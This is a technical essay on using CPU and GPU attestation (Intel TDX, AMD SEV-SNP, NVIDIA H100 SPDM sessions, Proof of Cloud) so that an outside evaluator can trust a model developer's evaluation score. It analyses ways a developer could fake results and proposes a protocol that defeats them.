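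Some cloud providers put a paravisor, a layer of their own code, between the hypervisor and the VM's operating system. Rezabek and colleagues note that outsiders can check this layer's measurement against its source only if the provider publishes it, and that Microsoft's paravisor for Azure was closed-source before OpenHCL. Without the source, the evaluator can check that the provider's code hasn't changed, but has to trust the provider about what the code does.

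On AMD processors, the evaluator could approve an image before launch by signing a small file, the identity block, that contains the expected launch measurement. If the host uses this file, the security processor refuses to complete the launch of any other image, and the report contains a hash of the evaluator's public key. The evaluator could then check the report for that hash instead of keeping a list of measurements. As with other signatures, though, an old image that the evaluator once signed would still pass.

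The hash *w* lets the evaluator confirm that the VM loaded the file the developer committed to, without seeing the weights. But the developer could have committed to the wrong model. To connect W with a product that customers use, the evaluator would need separate evidence, such as an attestation from the product's servers that includes the same *w*.

### Flaws, outside code and administrators

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead describe the launch measurement as "identity, not behavior". The hash will still match if E contains a grading mistake or a back door that its authors missed. But the evaluator can study E for as long as it likes before the run, and a matching hash then guarantees that the developer loaded the version the evaluator studied.

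Changes after loading are harder to detect. If an attacker exploits a bug in E while it runs, the registers may not change. Patidar and colleagues' system requests a new quote about every 72 minutes. This would catch a VM that had restarted with different software, but not an attack that stayed in memory and left the registers unchanged.

Such an attack could come through the weights, because the evaluator hasn't inspected them. PyTorch's traditional file format can contain Python code that runs when a program loads the file. A developer could hide code in W that changes E's grading rule in memory. Every register would still have its expected value, because *w* is the hash of the file with the hidden code. E should therefore accept weights only in a format that can't contain code, such as safetensors.

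The same reasoning applies to anything else E accepts from outside. If E downloads a plug-in or reads its pass mark from a web page, *e* doesn't cover the part that decides the result. The launcher can include known settings in *c*, and the image can block network access during the run.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can enter an attested confidential VM with full privileges by using an ordinary command, `kubectl exec`. In our example, the developer may be that administrator and could start the approved image, wait for the launcher to record the right digests, and then log in and edit the results.

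Researchers have proposed several defences. In Yang and colleagues' design, the VM rejects kubectl exec by default. After setup, it also permanently refuses containers that ask for special privileges, and the event log records this change. Schambach and colleagues assume that an administrator may still get into the VM. They use a kernel module, which is itself measured, to hash the AI application while it runs, and a separate service gives decryption keys only to an application with the right hash. They also disable the functions for copying a program's memory. They found no measurable slowdown compared with running the same model in a confidential VM without these protections.

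For a single evaluation, a simpler solution would be an image with no remote login and no command shell, and a launcher that accepts one job and then stops. The evaluator can check all of this by reading the base image's source.

### Proving that E finished and what it found

The registers show that the launcher loaded E, but E might have crashed after the first question, and the developer could still email the evaluator an invented score. The result therefore needs its own signature, made with a key that the evaluator can connect to the VM.

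The report data can provide that connection. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead describe how software in a VM can generate a key pair and place a hash of the public key in this field. Secret Network does something similar with the certificate for its VM's encrypted web connections, and puts a value for checking the GPU's evidence in the same field. The evaluator and developer could use the following procedure:

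1. The evaluator sends a new nonce *n*.
2. The launcher records *e*, *c* and *w* in RTMR[3]. It then generates a key pair and keeps the secret key in the VM's private memory.
3. The launcher requests a quote with the nonce and public key in the report data, and sends the quote and public key to the evaluator.
4. The launcher starts E. When E finishes normally, the launcher signs the nonce, the score and a hash of the full transcript of questions and answers.
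5. The evaluator checks the quote, and then uses the public key to check the signed result.

In symbols, if *s* is the score and *T* the transcript, the report data *D* and the signature σ are

$$D = \text{SHA-512}(n \,\|\, k_{\text{public}}), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}\big(k_{\text{secret}},\ n \,\|\, s \,\|\, H(T)\big)$$

A SHA-512 hash is 64 bytes, so it fills the report data exactly. The developer can't sign a false score without the secret key, which the agreed launcher never releases. The evaluator could also ask for the transcript, check its hash and regrade some of the answers.

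The evaluator should require the quote before E starts. A language model's output is often partly random, so a developer could run E ten times with the same nonce and send only the best result. This won't work if the evaluator accepts only the first public key it receives for each nonce, because every restarted VM generates a new key.

The developer can still stop a run that is going badly, because neither TDX nor SEV-SNP prevents the host from shutting down a VM. Machines also crash, and the evaluator can't tell a crash from a deliberate shutdown. It can, however, record every run that starts, publish the number that never finish, and agree in advance on how many failures it will tolerate.

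The signed result covers the answers that E received from its GPU, but the CPU's measurements don't show whether that GPU was a genuine H100.

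## Tying the GPU report to the confidential VM

A valid CPU quote and a valid H100 report from the developer show the evaluator that a confidential VM loaded E and W and that a genuine H100 with approved firmware exists somewhere, but not that the VM used that H100. If some other device produced the answers that E graded, the score could be false even though the quote and the report are both true.

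### How two valid reports can come from two machines

The H100 signs its measurements, the driver and VBIOS versions, and two nonces. None of these identifies the VM that asked for the report. The CPU's quote has the opposite gap, since it describes the VM's software but has no field for a GPU. A developer who gathers the two reports with its own tools can therefore mix them:

1. The developer starts the agreed image in a VM and attaches an H100 in devtools mode, the debugging setting. This GPU's own report would fail the comparison with NVIDIA's manifests.
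2. The developer forwards the evaluator's nonce to another H100, which is healthy and idle.
3. The evaluator receives the VM's quote and the idle GPU's report.

Both GPUs could be in the same server. NVIDIA's *580trd1 trusted computing solutions release notes* announced support for several confidential VMs on one machine, each with its own GPU.

Having both processors sign the same nonce doesn't tie the GPU report to the confidential VM. NVIDIA's nonce check tests whether the nonce in the report matches the one that went into the GPU, and any H100 will sign any nonce. Matching nonces show only that both processors signed after the evaluator chose the number, not that they are in the same machine.

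### Ways of joining the two reports

Engineers have proposed or built several ways of combining the evidence.

| Method | What joins the reports | How a swap could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reports with a common nonce | Both are fresh | The developer forwards the nonce to another GPU |
| GPU report covered by the CPU's report data | The CPU signs a value that depends on the GPU report | Software in the VM accepts a report from another GPU |
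| Combined token from one service | The service signs both results together | The service doesn't test whether the GPU is attached |
| Binding claim in the draft standard | The verifier states that the parts belong together | The draft doesn't define a test |

Patidar and colleagues put the GPU's evidence inside the CPU's. In each round of checks, software in their VM runs NVIDIA's attestation tool, adds details such as the GPU specifications, and embeds the combined data in the user-data field of the TDX quote. They don't describe the encoding. The field holds 64 bytes and a single H100 report is more than 3,500, so the field presumably holds a hash, with the full data sent alongside. If *R* is the GPU report and *n* the nonce, the report data could be

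$$D = \text{SHA-512}(n \,\|\, R)$$

Once the CPU has signed *D*, nobody, including the developer, can replace *R* with a different GPU report. But the CPU signs whatever 64 bytes the VM's software supplies, so if that software accepted a report from another machine, *D* would cover that report.

Patidar's team assumes that the machine's owner is hostile, so it also ties each VM to the internet address from which it first passed attestation. This makes it harder to move a VM elsewhere, but it probably wouldn't stop a swap within one data centre, where many machines can share an internet address.

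Intel's Trust Authority service produces a single signed token for the CPU and the GPU. Its client software collects evidence from the VM and from the GPU driver. Intel checks the VM's TDX quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service. It then checks the certificate on NVIDIA's response and copies that response into its own token. In Intel's sample, the token is valid for five minutes.

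The token lets the evaluator check one signature and write one policy for both processors. However, it is weak evidence that the GPU is attached to the VM. Intel's description of the system allows the GPU's server to be "local or remote", and the sample token has no claim that the GPU belongs to the VM. Intel's signature means that both sets of evidence passed, and they would also pass after the swap described above.

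The draft standard from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA includes a claim for whether all the components are "provably bound to each other". Kostal and colleagues call it `ear_all_submods_bound` in the July 2026 version, and its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The sample result sets it to "true", but the draft doesn't define what counts as proof or how a verifier should obtain it. Both the claim and a shared nonce are optional.

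This gap is odd in a document built around an "all-or-nothing" rule, although a standard format for results can reasonably let each verifier choose its own test. Two verifiers could then apply very different tests and both write "true", so an evaluator should find out what the verifier checked.

### The SPDM session and its keys

The encrypted session between the driver and the GPU is a better candidate for the missing link. W, the test questions, and the answers all pass through it, so whoever holds the GPU's end of the session can read E's inputs and choose its outputs. If the evaluator can identify the device at that end, it knows which device served the VM.

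NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a source file from its driver, shows how the session begins:

1. The driver contacts the GPU and they agree on a protocol version and algorithms. The driver stops if the result isn't what it expected.
2. The driver fetches the GPU's certificates.
3. The two sides run a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a line that others can read.
4. Both sides derive the session keys from that secret.

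In the exchange, the driver picks a temporary secret *a* and the GPU picks *b*. They send each other *A* and *B*, and both can then calculate *S*:

$$A = g^a, \qquad B = g^b, \qquad S = B^a = A^b = g^{ab}$$

Here *g* is a public value. Someone who sees *A* and *B* has no feasible way to calculate *S*. That person could still replace *B* with a value of their own, so SPDM has the device sign the exchange. In simplified form, the signature is

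$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(k_{\text{GPU}},\ H(\text{certificates} \,\|\, A \,\|\, B)\big)$$

The driver checks σ with the public key in the GPU's certificate. If that key belongs to a particular H100, only that H100 could have signed *B* and only it holds *b*, so the session must end inside that H100.

Gu and colleagues traced the 44 keys that the H100 and driver derive from the shared secret:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
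|---|---|---|
| GSP | The driver's instructions and the replies | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers between the CPU and the GSP | 2 |
| GSP | Notices about memory faults | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work submitted by drivers and ordinary programs | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands that wipe memory | 2 |
| Copy engines | Data travelling to and from the GPU | 32 |

The last row covers eight copy engines. Each engine has four keys, because it uses different keys for each transfer direction and for kernel drivers and ordinary programs. This gives 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 keys.

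The session can also reveal a reset during the run, which might not show up in a pair of GPU reports. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU can delete its session keys and wipe its memory during a reset. A replacement GPU wouldn't have the keys. If the developer reset or swapped the GPU while E was running, the driver and the device could no longer decrypt each other's messages. The driver could recover by starting a new session, which NVIDIA's code permits after an error, so the VM's software should treat any new session as a failed run.

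### Whether NVIDIA's software checks the session's identity

The session proves which GPU is attached only if someone checks the certificate used to open it. NVIDIA's driver doesn't fully check it when the session starts. The SPDM library lets a driver supply its own function for checking the certificate chain, and NVIDIA's always returns "true". Its programmers explained in a comment that the verifier is responsible for checking the chain and that the empty function avoids compatibility problems.

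(Another comment in the same file describes the fetching step as one that also validates the certificates, so the driver may do some checking there. It would be surprising if that included the full chain, given the first comment.)

Leaving this work to other software is not unusual. *Support SPDM certificate validation* (Francis, 2026) proposed Linux code for SPDM devices that checks whether a certificate chain is correctly formed but lets ordinary programs decide whether to trust its root.

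The driver also declines an SPDM option that would include a summary of the GPU's measurements in the key exchange. The session therefore starts before anyone has checked the GPU's identity or firmware. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots* describes the same order, explaining that the driver needs the session to encrypt the commands that boot the GPU and that the verifier authenticates the GPU afterwards. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the reverse order, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds, but the driver code and the forum reply are better evidence on this point.

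Checking later is fine if the verifier checks the same GPU that opened the session. To see what could go wrong, suppose the developer puts an imitation GPU, M, between the VM and a genuine H100, G. M might use either of two sets of certificates:

- **M's own invented certificates.** The driver's empty function accepts them, and M ends up with the session keys. When the verifier asks for a report, M passes the request to G and returns G's genuine report.
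- **G's certificates.** M now needs G's signature on the key exchange. It can get one by passing the driver's value *A* to G, but then only G knows *b*. M can carry the encrypted messages but can't read or change them.

M is harmless if it presents G's certificates when the session begins. If it presents fake ones, the outcome depends on which certificates the verifier sees later. If the driver gives the verifier the copy it saved when the session began, the verifier finds the fake chain and rejects it. If the driver asks the device for the certificates again, M can send G's real ones, and every check passes while M reads the weights and fabricates the answers.

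NVIDIA's code keeps an attestation certificate chain in the same record as the session, which suggests that the driver hands over the saved copy. If so, the ordinary chain check would also catch M, but NVIDIA hasn't documented this as a guarantee. In Intel's June 2026 sample, the claims from NVIDIA's verifier cover the report's certificates, nonce, signature and measurements, but none shows whether the report's key matches the session's. The source file carries copyright dates of 2022 to 2024, and newer drivers may behave differently. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that current NVIDIA software compares the two keys.

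M would be difficult to build because it would have to imitate the H100's boot process and much of its proprietary interface well enough for the driver to accept it. But the developer in the running example controls the host, could use real GPUs for most of the work, and might have a lot at stake in the score.

### How measured software can supply the link

The best argument for joint evidence is that the VM's own software can check that the GPU report came from the GPU it is using, and the CPU can prove that this software was running. The driver in the agreed image opens a session with its GPU. The launcher then checks that the GPU's report was signed with the key that opened the session, and refuses to start E if it wasn't.

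The CPU's part of this argument is strong, because the developer can't remove the comparison without changing RTMR[1].

The comparison needs new code. NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel driver, so the evaluator and developer could add a function that gives the launcher the certificate used to open the session. They would need to read the certificate-handling code in the exact release they plan to use. If that release uses different keys for sessions and reports, the launcher can compare the device identity certificates higher in each certificate chain, which are unique to each GPU.

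Replacing the empty function with a full certificate check would keep out M's invented certificates, but not a genuine H100 in devtools mode, which also has genuine certificates. If the host could redirect the report request to a healthy H100, both GPUs would pass the certificate check, and only comparing their keys would reveal the swap.

The launcher should decide for itself whether to start E rather than rely on the GPU-ready bit, which is already set in devtools mode. It should also refuse to start E if it finds more than one GPU, because E might otherwise use one that the launcher hadn't checked. Kostal and colleagues likewise assume that the set of devices stays fixed after start-up, and they require the system to block any GPU plugged in later. They reason that an attestation result describes only the moment when the verifier collected the evidence.

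The report comes after the session begins, but if the original session still works, the report should describe the firmware that opened it. The loaded firmware can't change without a reset, and a reset would end the session.

I think this argument succeeds, but it depends on the launcher's code. A bug in the comparison would leave every register with its expected value, so the evaluator should read this code as carefully as it reads E.

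### The complete protocol for the running example

The protocol uses one TDX VM with one H100, along with the image, launcher and expected registers from the previous section.

1. The evaluator sends a new 32-byte nonce *n*.
2. The VM starts, and the driver opens a session with the GPU. The launcher notes *p*, the public key that the GPU used to sign the key exchange.
3. The launcher requests a GPU report with the nonce *n*. It checks that the report *R* contains *n* and that its signature verifies with *p*. If either check fails, the launcher stops.
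4. The launcher copies W into private memory and records the hashes of E, its settings and W in RTMR[3].
5. The launcher generates a key pair for signing the result, and requests a CPU quote with the report data below.
6. The launcher sends the evaluator the quote, the event log, both public keys, the GPU's certificates and *R*.
7. The evaluator checks all of this evidence. If it passes, the evaluator sends a signed approval that includes *n*.
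8. The launcher checks the approval with a public key built into the image, sets the GPU-ready bit and starts E.
9. E finishes. The launcher confirms that the original GPU session is still open and signs *n*, the score and a hash of the transcript.
10. The evaluator checks this last signature and accepts the score.

The report data in step 5 joins the pieces:

$$D = \text{SHA-512}\big(n \,\|\, k_{\text{public}} \,\|\, p \,\|\, H(R)\big)$$

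Here $k_{\text{public}}$ is the public key for checking the result. Because *D* includes *p*, the evaluator can repeat the launcher's comparison by checking *R* with the same key. Each check rules out a different false claim:

| Check | False claim it excludes |
|---|---|
| *n* appears in *R* and *D* | "This evidence is new," when it comes from an earlier run |
| The CPU quote has a valid signature and certificates, and debugging is off | "This is a protected VM," when it is an imitation or the host can read its memory |
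| MRTD and RTMR[1] match | "The agreed driver and launcher ran," when the developer had edited one |
| RTMR[3] matches | "The launcher loaded E and W," when it loaded another program or model |
| *p* has a certificate chain ending in NVIDIA's root | "The attached device is an H100," when it is an imitation |
| The records in *R* match NVIDIA's manifests | "The H100 was in an approved state," when it had the wrong firmware or was in devtools mode |
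| *R* verifies with *p*, and *D* covers both | "The H100 in this report served this VM," when another device did |
| The original session is still open at the end | "The same GPU served the whole run," when the developer reset or replaced it |
| The result verifies with the key in *D* | "E produced this score," when the developer invented it |

The opening swap now fails in step 3. The devtools GPU opened the session, so *p* is its key, and the healthy GPU's report doesn't verify with *p*. If the developer sends the devtools GPU's own report instead, the launcher accepts it but the evaluator finds that the measurements don't match. M also fails, because it can either supply a *p* that it controls, which has no chain to NVIDIA's root, or supply G's key and lose access to the session.

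The approval in step 7 lets the evaluator withhold something until the checks pass, such as the decryption key for a secret set of test questions. The evaluator can encrypt that key so that only the attested VM can read it. Kostal and colleagues' draft includes a temporary encryption key for this kind of delivery. The approval isn't strictly necessary, because the evaluator could instead reject bad evidence after the run.

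The evaluator should set its own rules beforehand, including which security advisories it will tolerate, rather than rely on a verifier's overall pass. In the draft's sample result, the CPU platform passes despite having the status "OutOfDate" and two advisories against it. Intel's sample has the same status and six advisories.

The whole protocol rests on the CPU quote. Someone who could forge that quote could claim that the launcher made comparisons it never made.

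### Servers with eight H100s

A 200-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter needs 400 gigabytes for its weights alone, and one H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore split large models across several GPUs, which pass intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On an eight-GPU H100 server, a confidential VM can run a model split this way in Protected PCIe mode.

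With eight GPUs, the launcher needs to compare eight session keys with eight reports, because the driver keeps a separate SPDM session with each GPU. Each GPU may compute part of every answer, so one bad GPU could spoil the result. The launcher should refuse to start if any comparison fails, and *D* should cover all the reports.

The server's four switches carry traffic between the GPUs unencrypted, so a switch with altered firmware could change the numbers in transit. The evaluator should also ask for a signed report from each switch, which brings the total to twelve device reports. The evaluator also needs evidence that the switches that signed these reports are the ones connecting these GPUs. If each GPU's signed report listed its switches, and each switch's report listed its GPUs, a verifier could check that the lists matched.

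Existing combined formats don't cover all of this. One request to Intel's service can include up to eight GPUs, and the token gives a result for each GPU and an overall result. In Intel's example, one GPU fails and the overall result is also a failure. But the request's evidence list has no place for the switches. Kostal and colleagues' draft assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, which rules out splitting a model across GPUs in the usual way.

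Patidar and colleagues run their machines in Protected PCIe mode and attest all the attached GPUs in each round, but they don't describe checking the switches. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s, but its confidential-computing setup didn't support several GPUs in one VM, so their findings come from one GPU at a time. If an evaluation fits on one H100, the evaluator would be wise to insist on using only one.

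### What changes with Blackwell and direct device assignment

Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports tests on a TDX server with eight B200s. With well-configured software, confidential computing slowed large language model inference by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13%, which the study attributes entirely to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

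Encrypting these links makes it much harder to tamper with data between GPUs, but it doesn't prove which VM the GPUs serve. In the same tests, the CPU and each GPU still exchanged data through staging buffers and an SPDM session run by the driver, so the evaluator would need to compare the same keys as on an H100.

Direct device assignment could change that. It relies on TDISP, an industry protocol for attaching a device to a confidential VM. The CPU's trusted components help set up the connection, the device locks its configuration, and the VM can inspect the device's evidence before accepting it. The device can then read and write the VM's private memory without a staging buffer, while the hardware encrypts the link. Intel's version is TDX Connect.

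This would shift much of the work of linking the GPU to the VM from NVIDIA's driver to the processors. The CPU would keep track of which device it had connected to which VM, and an imitation such as M would have to pass the CPU's checks as well as the driver's. An outside evaluator would still need signed evidence of that connection. If the CPU's quote didn't include the GPU's identity, measured software would have to put it in the report data, as in step 5.

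Schambach and colleagues wrote in 2026 that NVIDIA did not yet support TDX Connect or AMD's equivalent for its confidential GPUs, and tests of the B200 in June 2026 still used staging buffers. Kostal and colleagues' draft has separate labels for a GPU attached through TDISP and one that uses a staging buffer, so a relying party could tell them apart.

### How long attestation takes

Schambach and colleagues timed joint attestation for EnclaveX, their system for confidential AI, using an Intel TDX VM and an H200, a later GPU of the H100's generation. Over 100 runs, collecting the CPU and GPU evidence and getting a verdict averaged 1.16 seconds. Their additional check on the application added about 0.015 seconds, for a total of just under 1.18 seconds.

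These times are probably lower than an evaluator would see. The verifier ran on the same machine as the VM, and Intel's certificate data was already stored there, so the figures leave out most network delays. The CPU was a pre-production model whose quotes Intel's library couldn't verify, so the team skipped that step. The team also skipped any GPU measurements its verifier didn't recognise.

Network services can add much more time. If NVIDIA's service is slow, the nonce in a request to Intel's service may expire before the check finishes, so Intel recommends that client software be ready to retry. In the protocol above, every retry should begin with a new nonce and a new quote. Even several retries would add little time to an hour-long evaluation, and hashing the weights could easily take longer than the attestation.

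## What the combined proof assumes about whoever holds the machine

The protocol for the running example depends on the CPU's quote, so the evaluator has to ask who could attack the CPU. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that confidential computing separates the company that runs the chip, the company that secures it, and the customer who controls the data. In this example, the developer controls the data and may also own the machine.

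| Role | Ordinary cloud use | Evaluation on the developer's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the machine | Cloud provider | Developer |
| Secures the chips | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA |
| Controls the program and data | Customer | Developer |
| Relies on the attestation | Customer | Evaluator |

A cloud customer distrusts the host, but the host has a reputation to lose and little to gain by attacking its own hardware. The developer has a stronger motive to attack, because a good score might decide whether it can release its model. It also needs to succeed only once, and it can work on the machine in private for as long as it likes.

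A developer who could sign false CPU quotes could pass all nine of the protocol's checks without running E. The false quote would contain the agreed MRTD and runtime registers. For *p*, the developer would use the key of a genuine, idle H100, which would supply a genuine report, so the developer would not need to forge any GPU evidence. The developer would then sign an invented score with its own result key. If the evaluator releases secret test questions once the quote passes, the developer would get those too.

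### What the chip makers exclude

AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020) treats the hypervisor, the host's firmware, other VMs and attached devices as malicious, and assumes they may work together. AMD says its technology can block some physical attacks, such as analysing removed memory chips. But it excludes attacks on the memory bus while the VM is running, on the grounds that they are very complex and need a lot of local access and resources.

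Intel (2026) sets out what its memory protection covers under TDX:

| What the attacker tries to do | By software | By physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Read the VM's memory | Protected | Partly protected |
| Alter it | Protected | Unprotected, or partly protected in a stricter mode |
| Put back old contents | Protected | Unprotected |

The stricter mode attaches a check value to each small block of memory. These values take up space that the server would otherwise use to correct memory errors, so the extra security makes the server somewhat less reliable.

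NVIDIA's threat model inherits the CPU makers' assumptions. According to Gu and colleagues, it also excludes attacks that open the GPU's package to probe its memory or internal connections, which would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. The H100 may well be harder to attack physically than the CPU, whose memory sits on separate modules. But the GPU's protection depends on the confidential VM, so the H100's physical resistance doesn't help much if the CPU's protection fails.

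In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat Intel's and AMD's attestation, and with it the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*).

Both CPU makers replied that such access was out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research didn't change its earlier position on physical attacks. AMD does sometimes fix problems outside its threat model. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 updates for a different flaw that also required physical access.

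The threat models also leave out some side-channel attacks, in which a host can sometimes infer secrets from a VM's timing or its pattern of memory use. AMD's *SNPeek* classes a recent set of these techniques as out of scope. In the running example, a developer who learned the result-signing key this way could sign a false score. The launcher should therefore use a cryptographic library whose timing and memory use don't depend on the key.

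The chip makers' position is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre. Rezabek and colleagues propose a remedy meant to show the verifier that the server is in one.

### How Proof of Cloud works

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses "Proof of Cloud" for any cryptographic proof that a confidential workload is running on hardware in a known operator's facility. The 2025 design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), adds a signed boot record from the server's own TPM (Trusted Platform Module), the kind of security chip that a virtual TPM imitates. The data-centre operator issues a certificate for the TPM, which is in effect a signed statement that the chip is in one of its machines.

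The more demanding version is for a bare-metal server, where the customer rents the whole machine and installs its own hypervisor:

1. The server starts, and an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor, a virtual TPM and a small attestation agent into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those two registers hold the approved values.
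3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key.
4. The confidential VM puts a hash of the same public key in its CPU quote.
5. The verifier collects the CPU quote and a quote from the virtual TPM. It checks the signatures, the nonce, the key hash and the operator's certificate, and confirms that the two sets of boot measurements agree.

The CPU quote now leads to the virtual TPM's key, from there to the physical TPM, and from there to the operator. In the protocol for the running example, the launcher could do step 4 by adding one more item to the report data. If *v* is the virtual TPM's public key, then

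$$D = \text{SHA-512}\big(n \,\|\, k_{\text{public}} \,\|\, p \,\|\, H(R) \,\|\, H(v)\big)$$

The comparison in step 5 is possible because the virtual TPM and the CPU measure some of the same software. Register 0 of the virtual TPM corresponds to MRTD, for example, and registers 2 to 5 correspond to RTMR[1]. Nothing in the virtual TPM corresponds to RTMR[3], which holds the digests of E and W, so the evaluator still depends on the CPU to identify the program.

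Matching measurements make it harder to relay requests, but they don't prove that two quotes came from one machine, since any two machines with the same software produce the same values. Suppose the developer runs the VM in its own building and forwards every TPM request to a rented machine in a real data centre. The measurements match only if the rented machine has booted the agreed image, which has no program for forwarding requests. An image that included one would produce different measurements.

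A simpler version works on an ordinary rented VM, where the cloud provider runs both the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, so the evaluator relies on the provider to operate them honestly. Rezabek and colleagues prefer the bare-metal version because the hardware measures the host's software. An evaluator might still reasonably choose the simpler version because it keeps the developer from administering the host.

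TPM certificates often reveal the cloud region and zone, which the developer may want to keep private. The measured launcher could do the comparison inside the VM and send the evaluator only the pass or fail result.

### What the team proved and measured

Rezabek and colleagues proved a theorem about DCEA in the universal composability framework, which tests a protocol by comparing it with an idealised version that is secure by definition. Their ideal is a processor that always reports truthfully whether it is in the cloud. In outline, the theorem is

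$$\text{ordinary confidential VM} + \text{DCEA} \;\approx\; \text{ideal VM that can prove its location}$$

The symbol ≈ means that no outside observer can tell the two apart, even if an attacker controls all the host's software. So when a verifier accepts the evidence, the VM and the TPM are on the same physical machine.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge the CPU's or TPM's signatures, and that nobody tampers with hardware in the operator's facility. The first assumption is awkward, because stolen CPU keys are much of the reason for wanting Proof of Cloud. The theorem doesn't cover a developer who extracts a key from a CPU in its own building and uses it to forge a quote that names a TPM in a genuine data centre.

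The evaluator can guard against a stolen signing key by also checking which CPU signed the quote. Each quote carries an identifier for one CPU platform, so a key stolen in the developer's building can't produce a quote that appears to come from the operator's server. Rezabek and colleagues mention that cloud providers could publish lists of these identifiers.

The team built a prototype with Intel TDX on Google Cloud and ran each step 500 times. A quote took about 0.3 seconds from a virtual TPM and 0.55 seconds from a physical one. A TDX quote took about 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud and 1.1 seconds on the team's own server. Comparing the measurements took another 0.2 seconds. The team reports a total of roughly 0.6 seconds, which fits the faster figures. The slower ones add up to about 1.9 seconds, which is still negligible for a single evaluation.

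Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the five cloud providers surveyed, only Google fully supported both versions of DCEA on TDX. DCEA also needs runtime registers, which SEV-SNP lacks, so it wouldn't currently work on Microsoft's machines that pair AMD processors with H100s.

### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel has its own form of Proof of Cloud, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The owner, typically a cloud provider, collects the identifiers of its machines and signs an endorsement for each. The verifier then looks for an endorsement that matches the identifier in the CPU quote.

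This addresses the stolen-key problem, as long as the CPU that lost its key isn't on the operator's list. It also requires building much less than DCEA does. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced a tool that extracts the identifiers from quotes and certificates. The draft result format by Kostal and colleagues already includes a 16-byte `platform_instance_id`, which appears to be the same identifier.

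However, an endorsement contains no information about the host's software, so it would remain valid even if the operator's machine ran a modified hypervisor that spies on the VM. Rezabek and colleagues suggest using the two systems together, with Intel's to identify the owner and DCEA to check the hypervisor. The possibility of stolen CPU keys gives the evaluator another good reason to combine them.

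If the developer owns the machine, an honest endorsement names the developer. This doesn't make the evaluation more secure, but the evaluator then knows that the party under examination has physical control of the machine.

### Whom the evaluator trusts instead

With Proof of Cloud, the evaluator trusts the data-centre operator instead of the developer. The operator has to guard the machine, certify only TPMs and CPUs it holds, and keep its records up to date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that someone could remove an endorsed machine from the building and it would continue to pass until its endorsement expires or the operator updates its inventory. The evaluator should therefore ask for short-lived endorsements and find out how the operator handles machines it retires or sends for repair.

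The argument from reputation is strongest for an operator with no stake in the score. It is weaker if the operator has invested in the developer or sells access to its models. It also applies to the company more than to its staff, since a technician who accepts a bribe doesn't bear most of the damage to the company's name. A rule that two people must be present whenever someone opens a server would protect the evaluator better than reputation alone.

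In simple cases, a contract with the cloud provider may be enough. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that Microsoft issues attestation tokens for its cloud and Google signs certificates for its virtual TPMs. They consider such tokens and certificates sufficient when the verifier has a contract with the provider. The evaluator could rent the machine itself and give the developer access to load W. This would keep the developer away from the hardware and give the evaluator a direct claim against the provider.

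Some developers will refuse to let their weights leave their buildings. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify hardware on a customer's premises using tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion sensors. An evaluator could adapt this by inspecting the server, sealing it, and checking the seals after the run. The team hasn't tested this arrangement, and its value would depend on how hard the seals are to defeat.

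### What the evaluator still has to trust the chip makers for

Location evidence does not change the chip makers' role. Intel runs the service that supplies certificates for its CPUs, lists of revoked certificates, and information about which firmware levels are current. AMD and NVIDIA control the signing keys for their own chips. Someone who obtained one of these companies' root keys could certify an imitation chip, and the protocol would not detect it. Rezabek and colleagues say their design does not address this risk or back doors in the CPU's microcode.

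The evaluator also depends on NVIDIA to write the GPU's firmware, publish the expected measurements and report which certificates it has revoked. If NVIDIA signed faulty firmware and published matching measurements, every check would pass. Gu and colleagues found that most components behind the H100's confidential-computing mode are closed, and that NVIDIA's public diagrams label the security processors without documenting most of what they do.

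In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber states on NVIDIA's behalf that its GPUs have no back doors or kill switches. NVIDIA would have a lot to lose if this were false, but attestation can't confirm the claim, because a matching hash shows only that the GPU loaded the firmware NVIDIA intended. For an AI evaluation, an undiscovered bug is probably a greater danger than a deliberate back door, since NVIDIA has no obvious reason to falsify one developer's score.

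Evaluators could make a targeted deception riskier by publishing the reference manifests they receive. If NVIDIA, or someone who had stolen its manifest-signing key, issued a special manifest for one developer, other evaluators could notice that it differed from theirs. Comparing manifests wouldn't help against a flaw in the firmware that everybody uses.

### A policy for out-of-date platforms

A platform with genuine keys and a trustworthy owner may still lack security updates. For example, Kostal and colleagues' sample token is marked "affirming" although it lists the CPU as "OutOfDate". This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the verifier applied a policy called `tdx-default-v1`, which evidently allows a platform whose firmware level dates from May 2025. An evaluator with stricter standards needs its own policy.

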